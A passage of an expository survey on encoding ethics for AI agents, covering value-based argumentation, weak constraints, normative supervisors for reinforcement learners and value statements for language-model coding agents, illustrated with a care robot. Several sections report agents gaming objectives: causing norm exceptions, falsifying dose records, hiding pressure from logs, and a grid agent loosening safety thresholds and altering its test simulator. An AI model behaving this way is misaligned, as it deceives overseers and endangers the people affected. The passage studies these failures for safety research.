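Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon generate the arguments from labels on changes of state, as in their river-crossing puzzle. For each value that an action promotes, they fill in a template: in these circumstances, the agent should perform this action, which will bring about new circumstances, achieve a goal and promote the value. One of the robot's arguments would be that the patient has refused the dose, so the robot should notify the nurse. The nurse would then offer the dose again, which would achieve the goal of the patient taking it and promote health.

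Each argument is then tested against a list of critical questions, including whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action would have the stated effect, whether it would demote some other value, and whether a different action would promote the same value. Atkinson's list has sixteen questions, compared with four in an earlier scheme by the philosopher Douglas Walton. An unfavourable answer becomes an attacking argument, and whether the attack succeeds depends on how the audience ranks the values involved.

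When all three responses to the refused dose are compared, this method produces a tie between reminding and notifying because they carry the same labels. The robot can do only one of them next, so their arguments attack each other, and both attacks succeed under every ranking because the value is the same. The patient's ranking still selects accepting. The nurse's ranking rules out accepting but leaves reminding and notifying tied. The designer could add another value, such as sparing the nurse unnecessary visits, or record how much each action promotes health, though recording amounts would bring back the scores that labels were meant to avoid.

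Atkinson and Bench-Capon applied their method to a dilemma about two diabetics. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to stay alive. Carla has insulin in her house, but Hal does not have permission to enter. They used the case to distinguish what Hal should do in his own interest, what he should do morally and what he should do by law. If only Carla's property is at stake, an audience that ranks life above property accepts the argument for taking the insulin. If Carla may need the insulin herself, her life may also be at stake, and the audience must also rank Hal's life against hers.

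*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) attaches values to statements about the world instead of to changes in it. Each agent sets a minimum for every value and accepts only the statements that meet all its minimums. Someone with a high minimum for taste, for example, will refuse bad coffee that a less demanding person would drink. An action is acceptable if it replaces statements the agent rejects with ones it accepts. "The patient has missed a dose" would then fail the nurse's minimum for health whatever the robot compared it with. The proposal leaves open how an agent should choose between two acceptable actions.

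### The Jiminy advisor

Bench-Capon's framework needs an audience to settle a dilemma, whereas *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that ranks stakeholders only as a last resort. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, since nobody can consult the stakeholders each time a device has to act. Some norms create obligations, some permit exceptions, and some classify situations, such as a rule that a signature on a document counts as a contract. The system builds arguments by applying the norms to the facts. Observed facts override classifications and obligations, and both classifications and permissions override obligations.

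Their main example is a smart speaker that picks up signs of a threat to many lives. The manufacturer is registered in Norway.

| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| The law | The manufacturer's device must comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. |
| Household | A device that collects data must protect its users' privacy. A device that detects a grave danger must report it. |
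| Manufacturer | A device that detects a grave danger must collect data without asking permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

The system looks for a dilemma at four levels and can stop at the first level where there is none.

1. It considers each stakeholder alone. The law recommends complying with the law, and the manufacturer recommends collecting data. The household's two norms conflict, and privacy wins because the example treats privacy as an attack on reporting but not the reverse. All three recommendations clash.
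2. It puts everyone's arguments into one framework. This gives two preferred extensions, one for collecting data and reporting the threat, and one for protecting privacy.
3. It merges the norms, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's classification now triggers the law's GDPR norm. This makes matters worse, because there are now three preferred extensions: complying with the law and the GDPR while reporting the threat, collecting data and reporting it, or complying with the GDPR and protecting privacy.
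4. It applies Jiminy's own rules about who takes priority. If a device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If there is a grave danger, the law outranks the household, and if there is none, the household outranks the law.

One extension remains at the fourth level. In it, the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat. It does not protect the household's privacy or collect data without permission.

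Merging norms can also settle a dilemma without ranking the stakeholders. In a variation, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a permission for companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. The permission comes from the law and is activated by a classification from the manufacturer, so combining the two settles the dilemma at the third level.

The main example depends heavily on a list of conflicts that all stakeholders share. In this list, complying with the law is incompatible with protecting privacy, but complying with the GDPR is compatible with protecting privacy. If we delete the conflict between law and privacy and keep everything else, including the priorities, the speaker protects privacy and does not report the threat. A stakeholder who checked only the norms and the priority rules would miss the entry that determined the outcome.

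The care robot could use the same procedure. Suppose the patient's norm is to tell nobody about a refusal, and the nurse's is to report every missed heart drug. If the law permits carers to share information about a dangerous refusal, that permission could settle the conflict at the third level. Otherwise, someone has to write a rule such as "if the dose is critical, the nurse outranks the patient". Liao and colleagues assume that such rules are given. Their procedure settles disputes over what counts as a danger before applying any priority, so the nurse cannot use a priority that depends on danger to win the argument over whether there is any.

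Each level adds arguments or attacks, and the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially. For urgent decisions, Liao and colleagues suggest that the system improve its recommendation level by level until time runs out. Even the fourth level may leave a dilemma, and the agent might then have to choose for itself.

An earlier version ranked values instead of stakeholders. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, imagined a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and must decide whether to call the police. Their ranking put legality first and health last. Each side's arguments promote several values, so the system needs a rule for comparing sets:

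- Under one rule, a set is at least as good as another if it can match each of the other's values with one that ranks at least as high. Calling the police wins, because only that side promotes legality.
- Under the other, a set is at least as good if all its values rank at least as high as the other's lowest. The sides tie, because health is the lowest value on both.

These two rules can give different answers even if the home's owners agree on every value and its rank. According to the 2018 paper, certification authorities are likely to supply the rankings for many systems, and users can set their own where little can go wrong.

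### Looking back from every outcome

Jiminy's arguments contain no probabilities, but a care robot can't be sure that a reminder will work. In hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a decision-maker considers how a decision would look afterwards under each possible outcome. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* adapts this procedure by weighing arguments about whole plans against each other. For every possible outcome of a plan, the program creates an argument that the plan was right even though it led to that outcome.

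An argument for one plan attacks an argument for another if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did the second plan's outcome violate a moral theory that the first plan's outcome did not?
- Was the second plan expected to violate that theory more than the first?

Under the second question, bad luck is not a reason for regret. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it chooses the beauty product, it can regret missing the chance to save lives. If it chooses the drug and the research fails, it has nothing to regret, because the drug was the better choice at the time.

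A plan's non-acceptability score is the sum of its outcomes' probabilities, each multiplied by the number of attacks on that outcome. The planner chooses a plan with the lowest score. If only expected utility matters, the plan that maximises it always scores 0, since no other plan can pass the second question. The procedure is therefore more useful when several theories conflict.

For example, in a simple version of Hal's dilemma, Hal must survive two hours until his next insulin delivery and has a 40% chance of surviving each hour without insulin. If he waits, he dies with probability 0.84. If he takes Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. The expected number of deaths is 0.84 if he waits and 0.5 if he takes Carla's insulin.

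Suppose these are the only two plans and the only theory is to minimise expected deaths. Waiting scores 0.84, because Hal would have reason to regret every outcome in which he waited and died. Stealing scores 0, even if both of them die. If we add an absolute ban on stealing and rank it equally with the first theory, every outcome of stealing becomes open to attack. Stealing then scores at least 1, which is worse than 0.84, so Hal should wait.

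The experiment used a longer version. The next delivery was 200 minutes away, and without insulin Hal had a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step. He had a 20% chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house, where he could leave a large or small sum as compensation. Without her insulin, Carla had a 10% chance of dying in each step.

| Theories and their ranks | Hal's plan | Non-acceptability |
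|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Both welfares and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and "no stealing without compensation" equal, Carla's welfare below | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

The ban did not change the plan this time, because waiting 200 minutes means almost certain death. The paper credits compensation with part of the fall from 0.237 to 0.147, but Carla's welfare also ranks lower in the last row. That change alone reduced the score from 0.109 to 0 in the cases without a ban, so the comparison doesn't show how much compensation contributed.

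A score of 0 can also mislead. When Hal's welfare is ranked first, Carla may still die, but the ranking blocks the attack that her death would otherwise produce. The score measures how well a plan withstands attacks under the chosen ranking, so it should not reassure a stakeholder at the bottom of that ranking.

Planning took 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop, for a problem with only 286 combinations of state and time. A plan can have exponentially many possible histories, and the program compares the arguments from all of them, so the researchers expect time and memory to grow exponentially. They recommend the current algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

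### Sergot's objection

Dyoub and colleagues report that the computer scientist Marek Sergot objected that the argumentation version of the insulin dilemma neither works well nor scales, but they do not give his reasons. His alternative, written in answer set programming, uses conditional commands that can have exceptions.

The worry about scale is reasonable. If every action promotes every value, three actions and two values give six arguments, and ten of each give a hundred. Critical questions can add more, and plans with several steps multiply the number again. But answer set programming has hard cases too, since deciding whether an ordinary program has any answer set is NP-complete. Sergot's version may well be shorter and faster for the insulin dilemma but no easier in the worst case.

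Interest has also moved away from argumentation. In the articles that Morgan and Wyner reviewed, terms such as "attack relation" were more common before 2015, while "stakeholder" and "value alignment" are more recent.

Argumentation provides a record of how a decision was made. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) suggests that it may make an agent's decisions easier to explain, because arguments convey a sense of cause. When the smart speaker reports the threat, it can explain that the household's privacy argument lost to the law's argument because a rule gave the law priority in view of the danger. The household can then dispute the rule or the claim that there was a danger.

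The weighted sum for the refused dose favoured notifying, but its totals don't show who lost. An argumentation record would show that notifying wins under the daughter's and the nurse's rankings and loses under the patient's. If the robot calls the nurse anyway, the patient can ask why the designers used the nurse's ranking. Producing that record takes almost no computation with two values and three known stakeholders. Sergot's objection is much stronger for a robot that plans a whole night's care with ten values, and the designers might reserve argumentation for the few decisions that people are likely to contest.

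## Combining rules with an optimising agent

A weighted sum always selects an action for the care robot, but never the reminder. The logic program selects the reminder, but produces no action when a missed dose is dangerous and the patient has not consented to a call. Designers can combine the two forms to cover these gaps, though the benefit depends on how much each form can already do what the other does.

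### Repairing the program with weak constraints

An ordinary constraint removes every answer set that breaks it. A weak constraint charges a penalty instead, and the solver looks for the answer set with the lowest total. In DLV, an ASP solver, a weak constraint starts with `:~` and ends with a weight and a level. Three of them can replace the care robot's constraints about danger and consent:

```
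:~ accept, danger. [5:1]
:~ remind, danger. [3:1]
:~ notify, not consent. [4:1]
```

Suppose the patient refuses again after a reminder, the dose is critical and there is no consent. Accepting now has a penalty of 5, reminding 3 and notifying 4, so the robot reminds the patient. In the other situations from the earlier table the program behaves as before, because at least one action still has a penalty of 0.

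The program gives an answer only because somebody chose the weights 5, 3 and 4. If the designers lower the weight on consent from 4 to 2, the robot notifies the nurse. These weights set how much each value counts against the others, as the weights in a reward do.

The second number in the brackets is the level, and the solver minimises penalties on higher levels first. If the constraints about danger are on level 2 and the one about consent is on level 1, the robot notifies, however large the weight on consent. If the designers swap the levels, it reminds instead. The levels form a strict priority ordering, so the repair brings back either weights or priorities. ASP's minimise statements, which tell the solver to minimise a weighted total, also bring them back.

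Weak constraints can even reproduce the ranking from the weighted sum. The stakeholders' totals were 13 for accepting, 12 for reminding and 17 for notifying. A program that gives penalties of 4 for accepting, 5 for reminding and 0 for notifying ranks the three actions in the same order.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses penalties like these to represent obligations in general. People sometimes cannot avoid breaking a norm, and a useful encoding must still determine what they should do. Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of obligation, cannot do this because two conflicting duties make everything obligatory. In one example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs to go to hospital. With helping the child on level 3 and keeping the promise on level 2, the program's result is that the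 parent should help the child.

In another example, a cottage must not have a fence. If it has one anyway, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, a fence is allowed. The rule about the sea is an exception to the ban on fences. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when someone has broken another rule. Encoding it as an exception would be a mistake, because the owner of a white fence has still broken the ban.

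This distinction matters for the care robot. Suppose the robot must tell the patient if it calls the nurse without consent. If this rule were written as an exception, the robot could call without consent at any time, provided it told the patient afterwards.

Hatschka and colleagues note that their weights and levels make all obligations comparable. A stakeholder who thinks that consent and safety cannot be ranked against each other cannot express that view in such a program. Giving the two equal weights would mean that they matter equally, which is a different view.

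### Restating a duty as something to maximise

An objective can also reproduce a rule, for instance by including a sufficiently large penalty for breaking it. Philosophers have debated the much broader claim that any moral theory can be restated as an instruction to maximise something. They call this kind of restatement consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method as combining the principle that people should bring about the best available outcome with a ranking of outcomes, so that together they give the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as the original theory in every possible world.

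This works for the refused dose. A designer can give 1 point to any action the rules permit and 0 to the rest. After a first refusal, if there is no danger, the reminder then scores highest.

Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, translates an absolute ban on lying, as an example, into roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. Without the word "own", a person would have to lie once to stop two others from lying.

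Infinite disvalue works poorly for a robot that reasons with probabilities. If everything the robot could say has a small chance of misleading the patient, every policy that involves talking has an expected value of minus infinity, so a careful robot scores the same as a careless one.

If every theory could be restated in this way, consequentialism would have no content of its own. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories resist. Brown defines consequentialism precisely and breaks the definition into three conditions, each of which some moral theories violate:

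- Everyone uses the same ranking of outcomes. The restated ban on lying violates this, because each person's ranking singles out that person's lies.
- At least one available action is always permissible. The care robot's original program violates this when there is danger without consent, because it forbids all three actions. An objective always gives some action the highest score, so it cannot express the verdict that every choice is wrong.
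- Two options compare in the same way whatever else is available. Suppose a rule forbids the most intrusive action on offer. When the robot can accept, remind or notify, it may accept or remind, so those two must tie for best. When no nurse is on duty, reminding is the most intrusive action left, so accepting must rank above it. No single ranking gives both results.

One reply is to treat "reminding when a nurse was available" and "reminding when no nurse was available" as different outcomes and rank them separately. This makes the restatement work, but the designer then has to consult the rule to write the ranking.

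Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a similar circularity in engineering. Other researchers have proved that no step-by-step reward can capture certain requirements about how events unfold over time. A designer could instead assign a utility to each complete history, but would need a criterion for choosing those utilities. Stating that criterion precisely means writing the duty down in logic, which the utility was supposed to make unnecessary. This is a good reason to leave the duty as a rule and use the reward only for the task.

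### Filtering a learner's actions

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, put a rule checker between a learning agent and its actions. They call it a normative supervisor, and it works as follows at every step:

1. The supervisor receives the facts of the situation and the available actions.
2. A theorem prover applies the norms to the facts and derives which actions are forbidden.
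3. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the one that its policy rates highest among the rest.
4. If no action is left, the supervisor counts, for each action, the rules that apply if the agent takes it and subtracts the rules that the action defeats. It passes on the action with the highest score, as the lesser evil, and records what happened.

The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. They are separate from the policy, so designers can change them without retraining the agent.

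The researchers tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, a video game in which the player's character eats pellets in a maze with two roaming ghosts. Touching a ghost normally loses the game. But after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each.

The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. Pac-Man can only move in four directions or stop, so the supervisor also needs rules that define which moves count as eating a ghost. One of them counts moving north if a scared ghost could end up in the same square. The agent trained on 250 games and then played 1,000 test games under each set of norms.

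| Norms enforced | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts and stay off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten by about 98% and hardly changed how often Pac-Man won. Nearly all the remaining violations happened when scared ghosts had trapped Pac-Man and every move risked eating one.

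The last row shows how a filter can go wrong. Pac-Man doesn't need power pellets to win, yet it lost most games when it had to avoid them. One reason is that its policy didn't account for the squares the supervisor would block. When the supervisor removed the best move, the next best was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay there until a ghost caught it. A care robot whose policy relies on calling the nurse might similarly do nothing useful when a rule blocks the call.

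Permissions caused a different problem. In another test, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any number of ghosts once it had broken the vegan norm. It broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 under the plain vegan norm. Each extra ghost earned points, so the agent learned to get into situations where it could not avoid eating the first one.

Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor with weak constraints. They report that it was faster, averaging 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1, and that Pac-Man ate fewer ghosts under both the vegan norm and the norm that protects only blue ghosts, but the improvement in compliance is doubtful. Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of 43, a difference that could easily be chance. For the blue-ghost norm, their figures for the older supervisor match those from a preliminary test of 100 games, in which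 Pac-Man ate one blue ghost. In the full test of 1,000 games, Neufeld and colleagues recorded no blue ghosts eaten.

### Punishing violations during training

A filter blocks bad actions but doesn't change the policy that produces them. The agent's actions can instead be checked against the rules while it is learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), the supervisor does this, and the agent receives a punishment for each violation.

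Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, apply a related method to agents that use neural networks. They write the conditions for violating each norm in temporal logic and convert them into a small automaton, which tracks, for example, whether a deadline is still running. The agent can see the automaton's state and loses points whenever the automaton registers a violation. They punish violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent could earn more compliance rewards by prolonging its task.

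The norms in this design are rules, but the penalties are weights that somebody must set. An exact calculation like the one for a sufficient weight would take far too much computing, so the researchers had a search program try 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points per violation. The program kept the combination whose agents did best on a measure that combines the game score with compliance. In that measure, a norm counts ten times as much with each step up in priority.

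They used a factor of ten rather than a strict priority ordering, so a large improvement on a minor norm can make up for a slight loss on a major one. Under a strict ordering, a self-driving car would never leave its garage, because any trip carries some risk of a collision.

In the most revealing test, Pac-Man has two conflicting duties. It must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and it must not eat ghosts. The first duty takes priority, so the best it can do is eat exactly one ghost. The researchers trained agents with the same penalties but two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN.

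| | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the agent reached 100 points without eating a ghost | 4% | 41% |
| Violations of the ban on eating ghosts, per game | 1.03 | 0.09 |
| Games won | 82% | 18% |
| Average score | 909 | 44 |

The PPO agents came close to the ideal. The DQN agents ate a ghost in fewer than one game in ten, and in about half of their games they neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline. In those games their score must have stayed below 100, so they met the duty only because they played too badly for it to fall due. Both sets of agents had the same rules and weights, so even a complete description of the encoding would not have predicted their behaviour.

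The penalties worked well on simpler norms. PPO agents broke the vegan norm 0.005 times per game, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for two earlier methods that use ASP to plan around violations. Unlike this method, those two need an abstract model of the game. The penalties worked less well when Pac-Man was allowed to eat one ghost but not the other. The PPO agents seldom broke this norm, but they also mostly avoided the permitted ghost, probably because they had trouble telling the two apart.

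### Searching only among permitted policies

A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty for breaking a rule. To prevent this, Makarova and Abbas keep the rule separate from the reward and have the agent search only among policies that satisfy it. Their rules are logical statements about what happens over time, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering the hazard first", whereas a constrained MDP puts a numerical limit on a second reward.

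Their algorithm improves a policy one state at a time:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the rule.
2. At one state, find the actions that keep the probability of success from that state at or above the required level.
3. Switch to the one with the highest return, if this improves the policy.
4. Repeat this for the other states, and stop when a full pass changes nothing.

The paper presents a proof that the final policy satisfies the rule and that no permitted switch at a single state would improve it. A policy that differs at several states may still be better.

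This happened in a test on a six-state grid, where the algorithm stopped at an inferior policy. Makarova and Abbas then let it make some switches at random. For the rule about the hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting. Real tasks have far more states, so the test is at most a proof of concept.

Step 2 also has a gap, because the rule concerns the probability of success from the start of the task, but the algorithm checks the probability from the state where it is changing the action. Suppose the care robot must give patients at least a 50% chance of taking a refused dose. Half of the patients will never take it. The other half hesitate, and a full explanation always persuades them, so the robot just meets the requirement. A quick reminder persuades only half of those who hesitate, but it passes the check because the chance of success from that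 state is 50%. The robot switches to the reminder to save time, and now only a quarter of all patients take the dose. The proof wrongly assumes that passing the check always keeps the whole policy within the rule. To close the gap, the algorithm would have to recalculate the probability from the start before accepting each switch.

### Letting an optimiser choose the rules

Designers can also use optimisation before the agent acts, to choose which norms to give it. Serramià Amorós and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, define one function relating actions to values and another relating norms to values. They use these functions to compute how well a set of norms aligns with the values, then find the best set with off-the-shelf optimisation software. They illustrate the method with the European Value Study, a survey of people's values.

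In this simplified version for the care robot, the scores for each norm in the second and third columns are invented, and the other columns apply the stakeholders' weights.

| Candidate norm | Autonomy | Health | Patient's weights | Nurse's weights | Average weights of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not notify after a refusal unless there is danger | 10 | −3 | 7.4 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| Do not accept before one reminder | −2 | 5 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
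| Always notify after a refusal | −10 | 10 | −6.0 | 6.0 | 1.3 |

The robot can't follow both the norm against notifying and the norm that requires it. With the patient's weights, the best set of norms contains only the norm against notifying. With the nurse's weights, it contains the norm that requires notifying and the one about reminders. With the average weights, it contains the norm against notifying and the one about reminders.

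Under that last set, the robot answers a first refusal with a reminder if there is no danger. When the designers applied the same average weights directly to the three actions, the robot notified the nurse. This particular contrast results from the invented scores, but the same weights can easily lead to different behaviour when used to choose actions rather than rules.

Selecting rules lets stakeholders read the result before the robot acts on it. But adding up scores for separate norms can be misleading. The norm about reminders adds 3.6 points to the nurse's set even though it changes nothing, because a robot that always notifies never accepts a refusal.

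### From stakeholders' norms to a trained agent

Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, connects several of these steps in a pipeline. The pipeline builds on the Jiminy advisor, Neufeld's method of judging actions during training, and AJAR, an earlier system that turns moral judgments into a number and combines it with the task reward.

One part of the pipeline extracts the reasons why a norm lapses in some situations and why it may apply again. Writing these by hand is laborious because exceptions can have exceptions of their own. For example, the care robot's rule against calling without consent might lapse when there is danger, but apply again if the patient has signed a refusal of treatment. Advisors then use these reasons to judge whether the agent has broken a norm in its current situation. The agent learns by trial and error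 under their supervision, which lets it adapt to situations the stakeholders did not foresee.

With this design, people can inspect the reasoning about norms. A daughter could find out, for example, why the advisors count a call as a violation. But the learned policy remains as opaque as before, so she could not find out why the robot made the call.

An agent that learns under norms with exceptions may also learn to cause the exceptions. The thesis calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. For example, if the care robot need not give a reminder when the patient is asleep, it could avoid the duty by arriving late.

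### Values written as text

Developers of agents based on large language models mostly write values in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, for example, a list of principles guides the model's training. Developers can also put values in the instructions that a trained model reads while it works.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested whether such instructions make a difference. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, repeatedly improved a program for solving a task and read the same instruction file at the start of every session. The file combined firm rules, such as not altering the scoring system, with a short statement of values to guide choices that the task left open.

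The statements came from the four broad groups of Schwartz's ten values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The openness statement, for example, included the instruction to "prefer the bold transformation ... over the safe incremental tweak". One control group received no value statement, and another received irrelevant text of similar length. The researchers used six tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing a version of Tetris. They did ten runs of 15 sessions for each combination of task and statement.

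They compared final scores using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a run with the statement scores higher than a run without values, minus the chance that it scores lower.

| Text in the instructions | Cliff's delta, all tasks |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 |
| Irrelevant text | −0.06 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 |
| Conservation | −0.27 |

A delta of 0.38 means an openness run beat a run without values about 69% of the time. The results for self-enhancement and irrelevant text were not statistically significant. On one task, however, irrelevant text alone significantly lowered the score, so small effects on single tasks deserve caution.

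The agents also wrote different programs. On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, every openness run beat every conservation run, and the two groups used different search methods. The openness runs produced longer and more complex programs. Reviewing models rated these programs as harder to maintain on the two tasks where the researchers checked maintainability.

The statements had more influence when the agent had more freedom. In the sliding-tile game 2048, average scores varied much more between statements when the agent could rewrite the whole program than when it could only adjust the settings of a fixed one. This fits the idea that values guide the choices that goals and rules leave open.

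The researchers also rewrote the openness statement as rules to follow, outcomes to aim for and character traits, each meant to express the same disposition. All three versions scored below the original, and the drop was significant for the rules and the outcomes. Changing how a value is encoded can therefore alter behaviour even when the encoding is plain text and the intended value stays the same.

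Liang and colleagues also let agents revise their own values on the polygon problem. Most of the value statements grew to several times their original length and became specific to the task, and the differences between the groups shrank to about a third of what they had been. If a care home let its robot redefine "autonomy" after every shift, the word might no longer mean what the patient had agreed to.

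This is good evidence that a few lines of text can change what a capable agent does. The experiment measured scores on coding tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether such text protects stakeholders. "Prefer bold changes" is also closer to advice about working style than to a moral value. The paper warns that higher scores do not make a value statement ethically preferable or an agent safe.

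### Whether explicit rules are more reliable

Morgan and Wyner suggest that explicit encodings may be more reliable than language models, because the models handled irrelevant information poorly and made reasoning errors that the prompting techniques of the time could not fix.

This is out of date as a general description of language models. Over 15 sessions, the agents in the coding experiment built on their own earlier work, and their best circle packings beat those of AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two AI systems designed to discover better programs. But those agents could catch their mistakes by running a scorer on every change, and nobody has an equivalent scorer for whether a robot respected a patient's autonomy.

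A solver still has the advantage of always deriving exactly what follows from its rules and facts, while a statement of values only makes some behaviour more likely. On Claude Haiku, a weaker model, the difference between openness and conservation disappeared.

But correct derivations don't guarantee correct behaviour. In the preliminary Pac-Man test, Pac-Man ate the single blue ghost without breaking any encoded rule. Both characters moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the game made the ghost edible just after Pac-Man had committed to its move. The theorem prover made no error, but no rule covered this case. The researchers later added one. A language model acting on the norm's purpose might have avoided the pellet, though it might also have eaten a ghost that a rule would have protected.

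A sensible design for the care robot would have a language model talk to the patient and propose actions, and a solver check each proposal against the few rules that must always hold. The Pac-Man supervisor already works this way, since it needs only the facts and a list of possible actions. The care robot's solver, however, would depend on the language model for some of its facts. If the model reported a dangerous refusal as harmless, the solver would correctly derive that the robot may accept the refusal.

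## Finding mistakes in the encoding

Designers can find many of the mistakes in a set of rules by examining the rules themselves. If one norm requires the robot to call the nurse and another forbids it, designers can spot the contradiction before the robot works with patients. A reward can't contain this kind of contradiction, because at least one policy is best whatever numbers the designers choose. A mistake in a reward therefore appears only in the agent's behaviour, and sometimes only after the agent has become very good at its task.

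### Flawed objectives and capable agents

In the ward example, the designers want healthier patients but reward the robot for doses. Suppose the software counts a dose whenever the ward's records show one. The count is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for patients' health. A less capable robot can raise the count only by getting patients to take their pills, but a more capable one with access to the records could also enter doses that nobody swallowed.

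Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions, maximising almost any fixed proxy leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Their model has three parts:

- The true reward scores every outcome from −1 to 1 according to the designer's preferences, which are too complex to write down in full.
- The proxy reward is what the designer actually supplies, before the agent learns about its environment.
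- The agent comes to know its environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Both rewards depend only on outcomes, so Marklund and colleagues call them consequentialist. Their result doesn't cover objectives that score the agent's actions directly, as when developers train an agent to imitate people. But an outcome can be a whole history of observations, including the ward's log. A penalty for logged pressure is therefore consequentialist, and the robot can avoid it by not pressuring patients or by keeping the pressure out of the log.

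The researchers define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world into something nobody wanted. A catastrophe is any result worse than a chosen threshold between these two outcomes. By this definition, the danger comes from competence, so an agent that does nothing is safe.

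The main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences a safe proxy must contain. In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the minimum number of bits is

(1/a) × [ s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q)) ]

Here q is the share of outcomes that are safe, s is the designer's required probability of a safe outcome, and a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome.

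The factor 1/a is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If a is one in a thousand, we can picture the outcomes sorted into a thousand groups, only one of which will be reachable. The proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, or at least in enough groups to achieve s. The bracketed term is the information needed to do this for each group.

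If one outcome in 100 is safe and the designer wants a safe result half the time, the bracketed term is 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits if a is one in a million, and at least 2.3 billion if a is one in a billion. One person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so a designer who taught the agent through such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them in the first case. A large AI company could collect that many, but a care home couldn't.

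Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be far worse. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The agent scores very well on the proxy until there is a catastrophic blackout. They suggest that describing one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

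The designer could patch this proxy by forbidding changes to the thresholds. Marklund and colleagues agree that no single failure is inevitable, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

The theorem needs strong assumptions, though. One is that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other. A second version of the theorem lets outcomes form clusters of equal value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because a cluster may be no easier to reach than a single outcome. This is the weakest step in the argument, because some clusters are much easier to reach. A robot can't make an evening on a ward unfold in exactly one way, but it can almost always bring about one of the countless evenings in which it stands still and the ward carries on as usual. If those evenings are about equally good, a designer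 can make the robot safe by ranking that cluster first, which takes very little information. But that robot would be useless, and the difficulty returns when the designer wants it to do more than stand still.

The designer in the model also knows nothing about the environment beyond the preferences themselves. Real designers know a lot about wards and can guess that a robot might tamper with the records. Developers also usually stop training an AI system and then deploy it unchanged, so it may not be maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

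### Limiting the pressure to optimise

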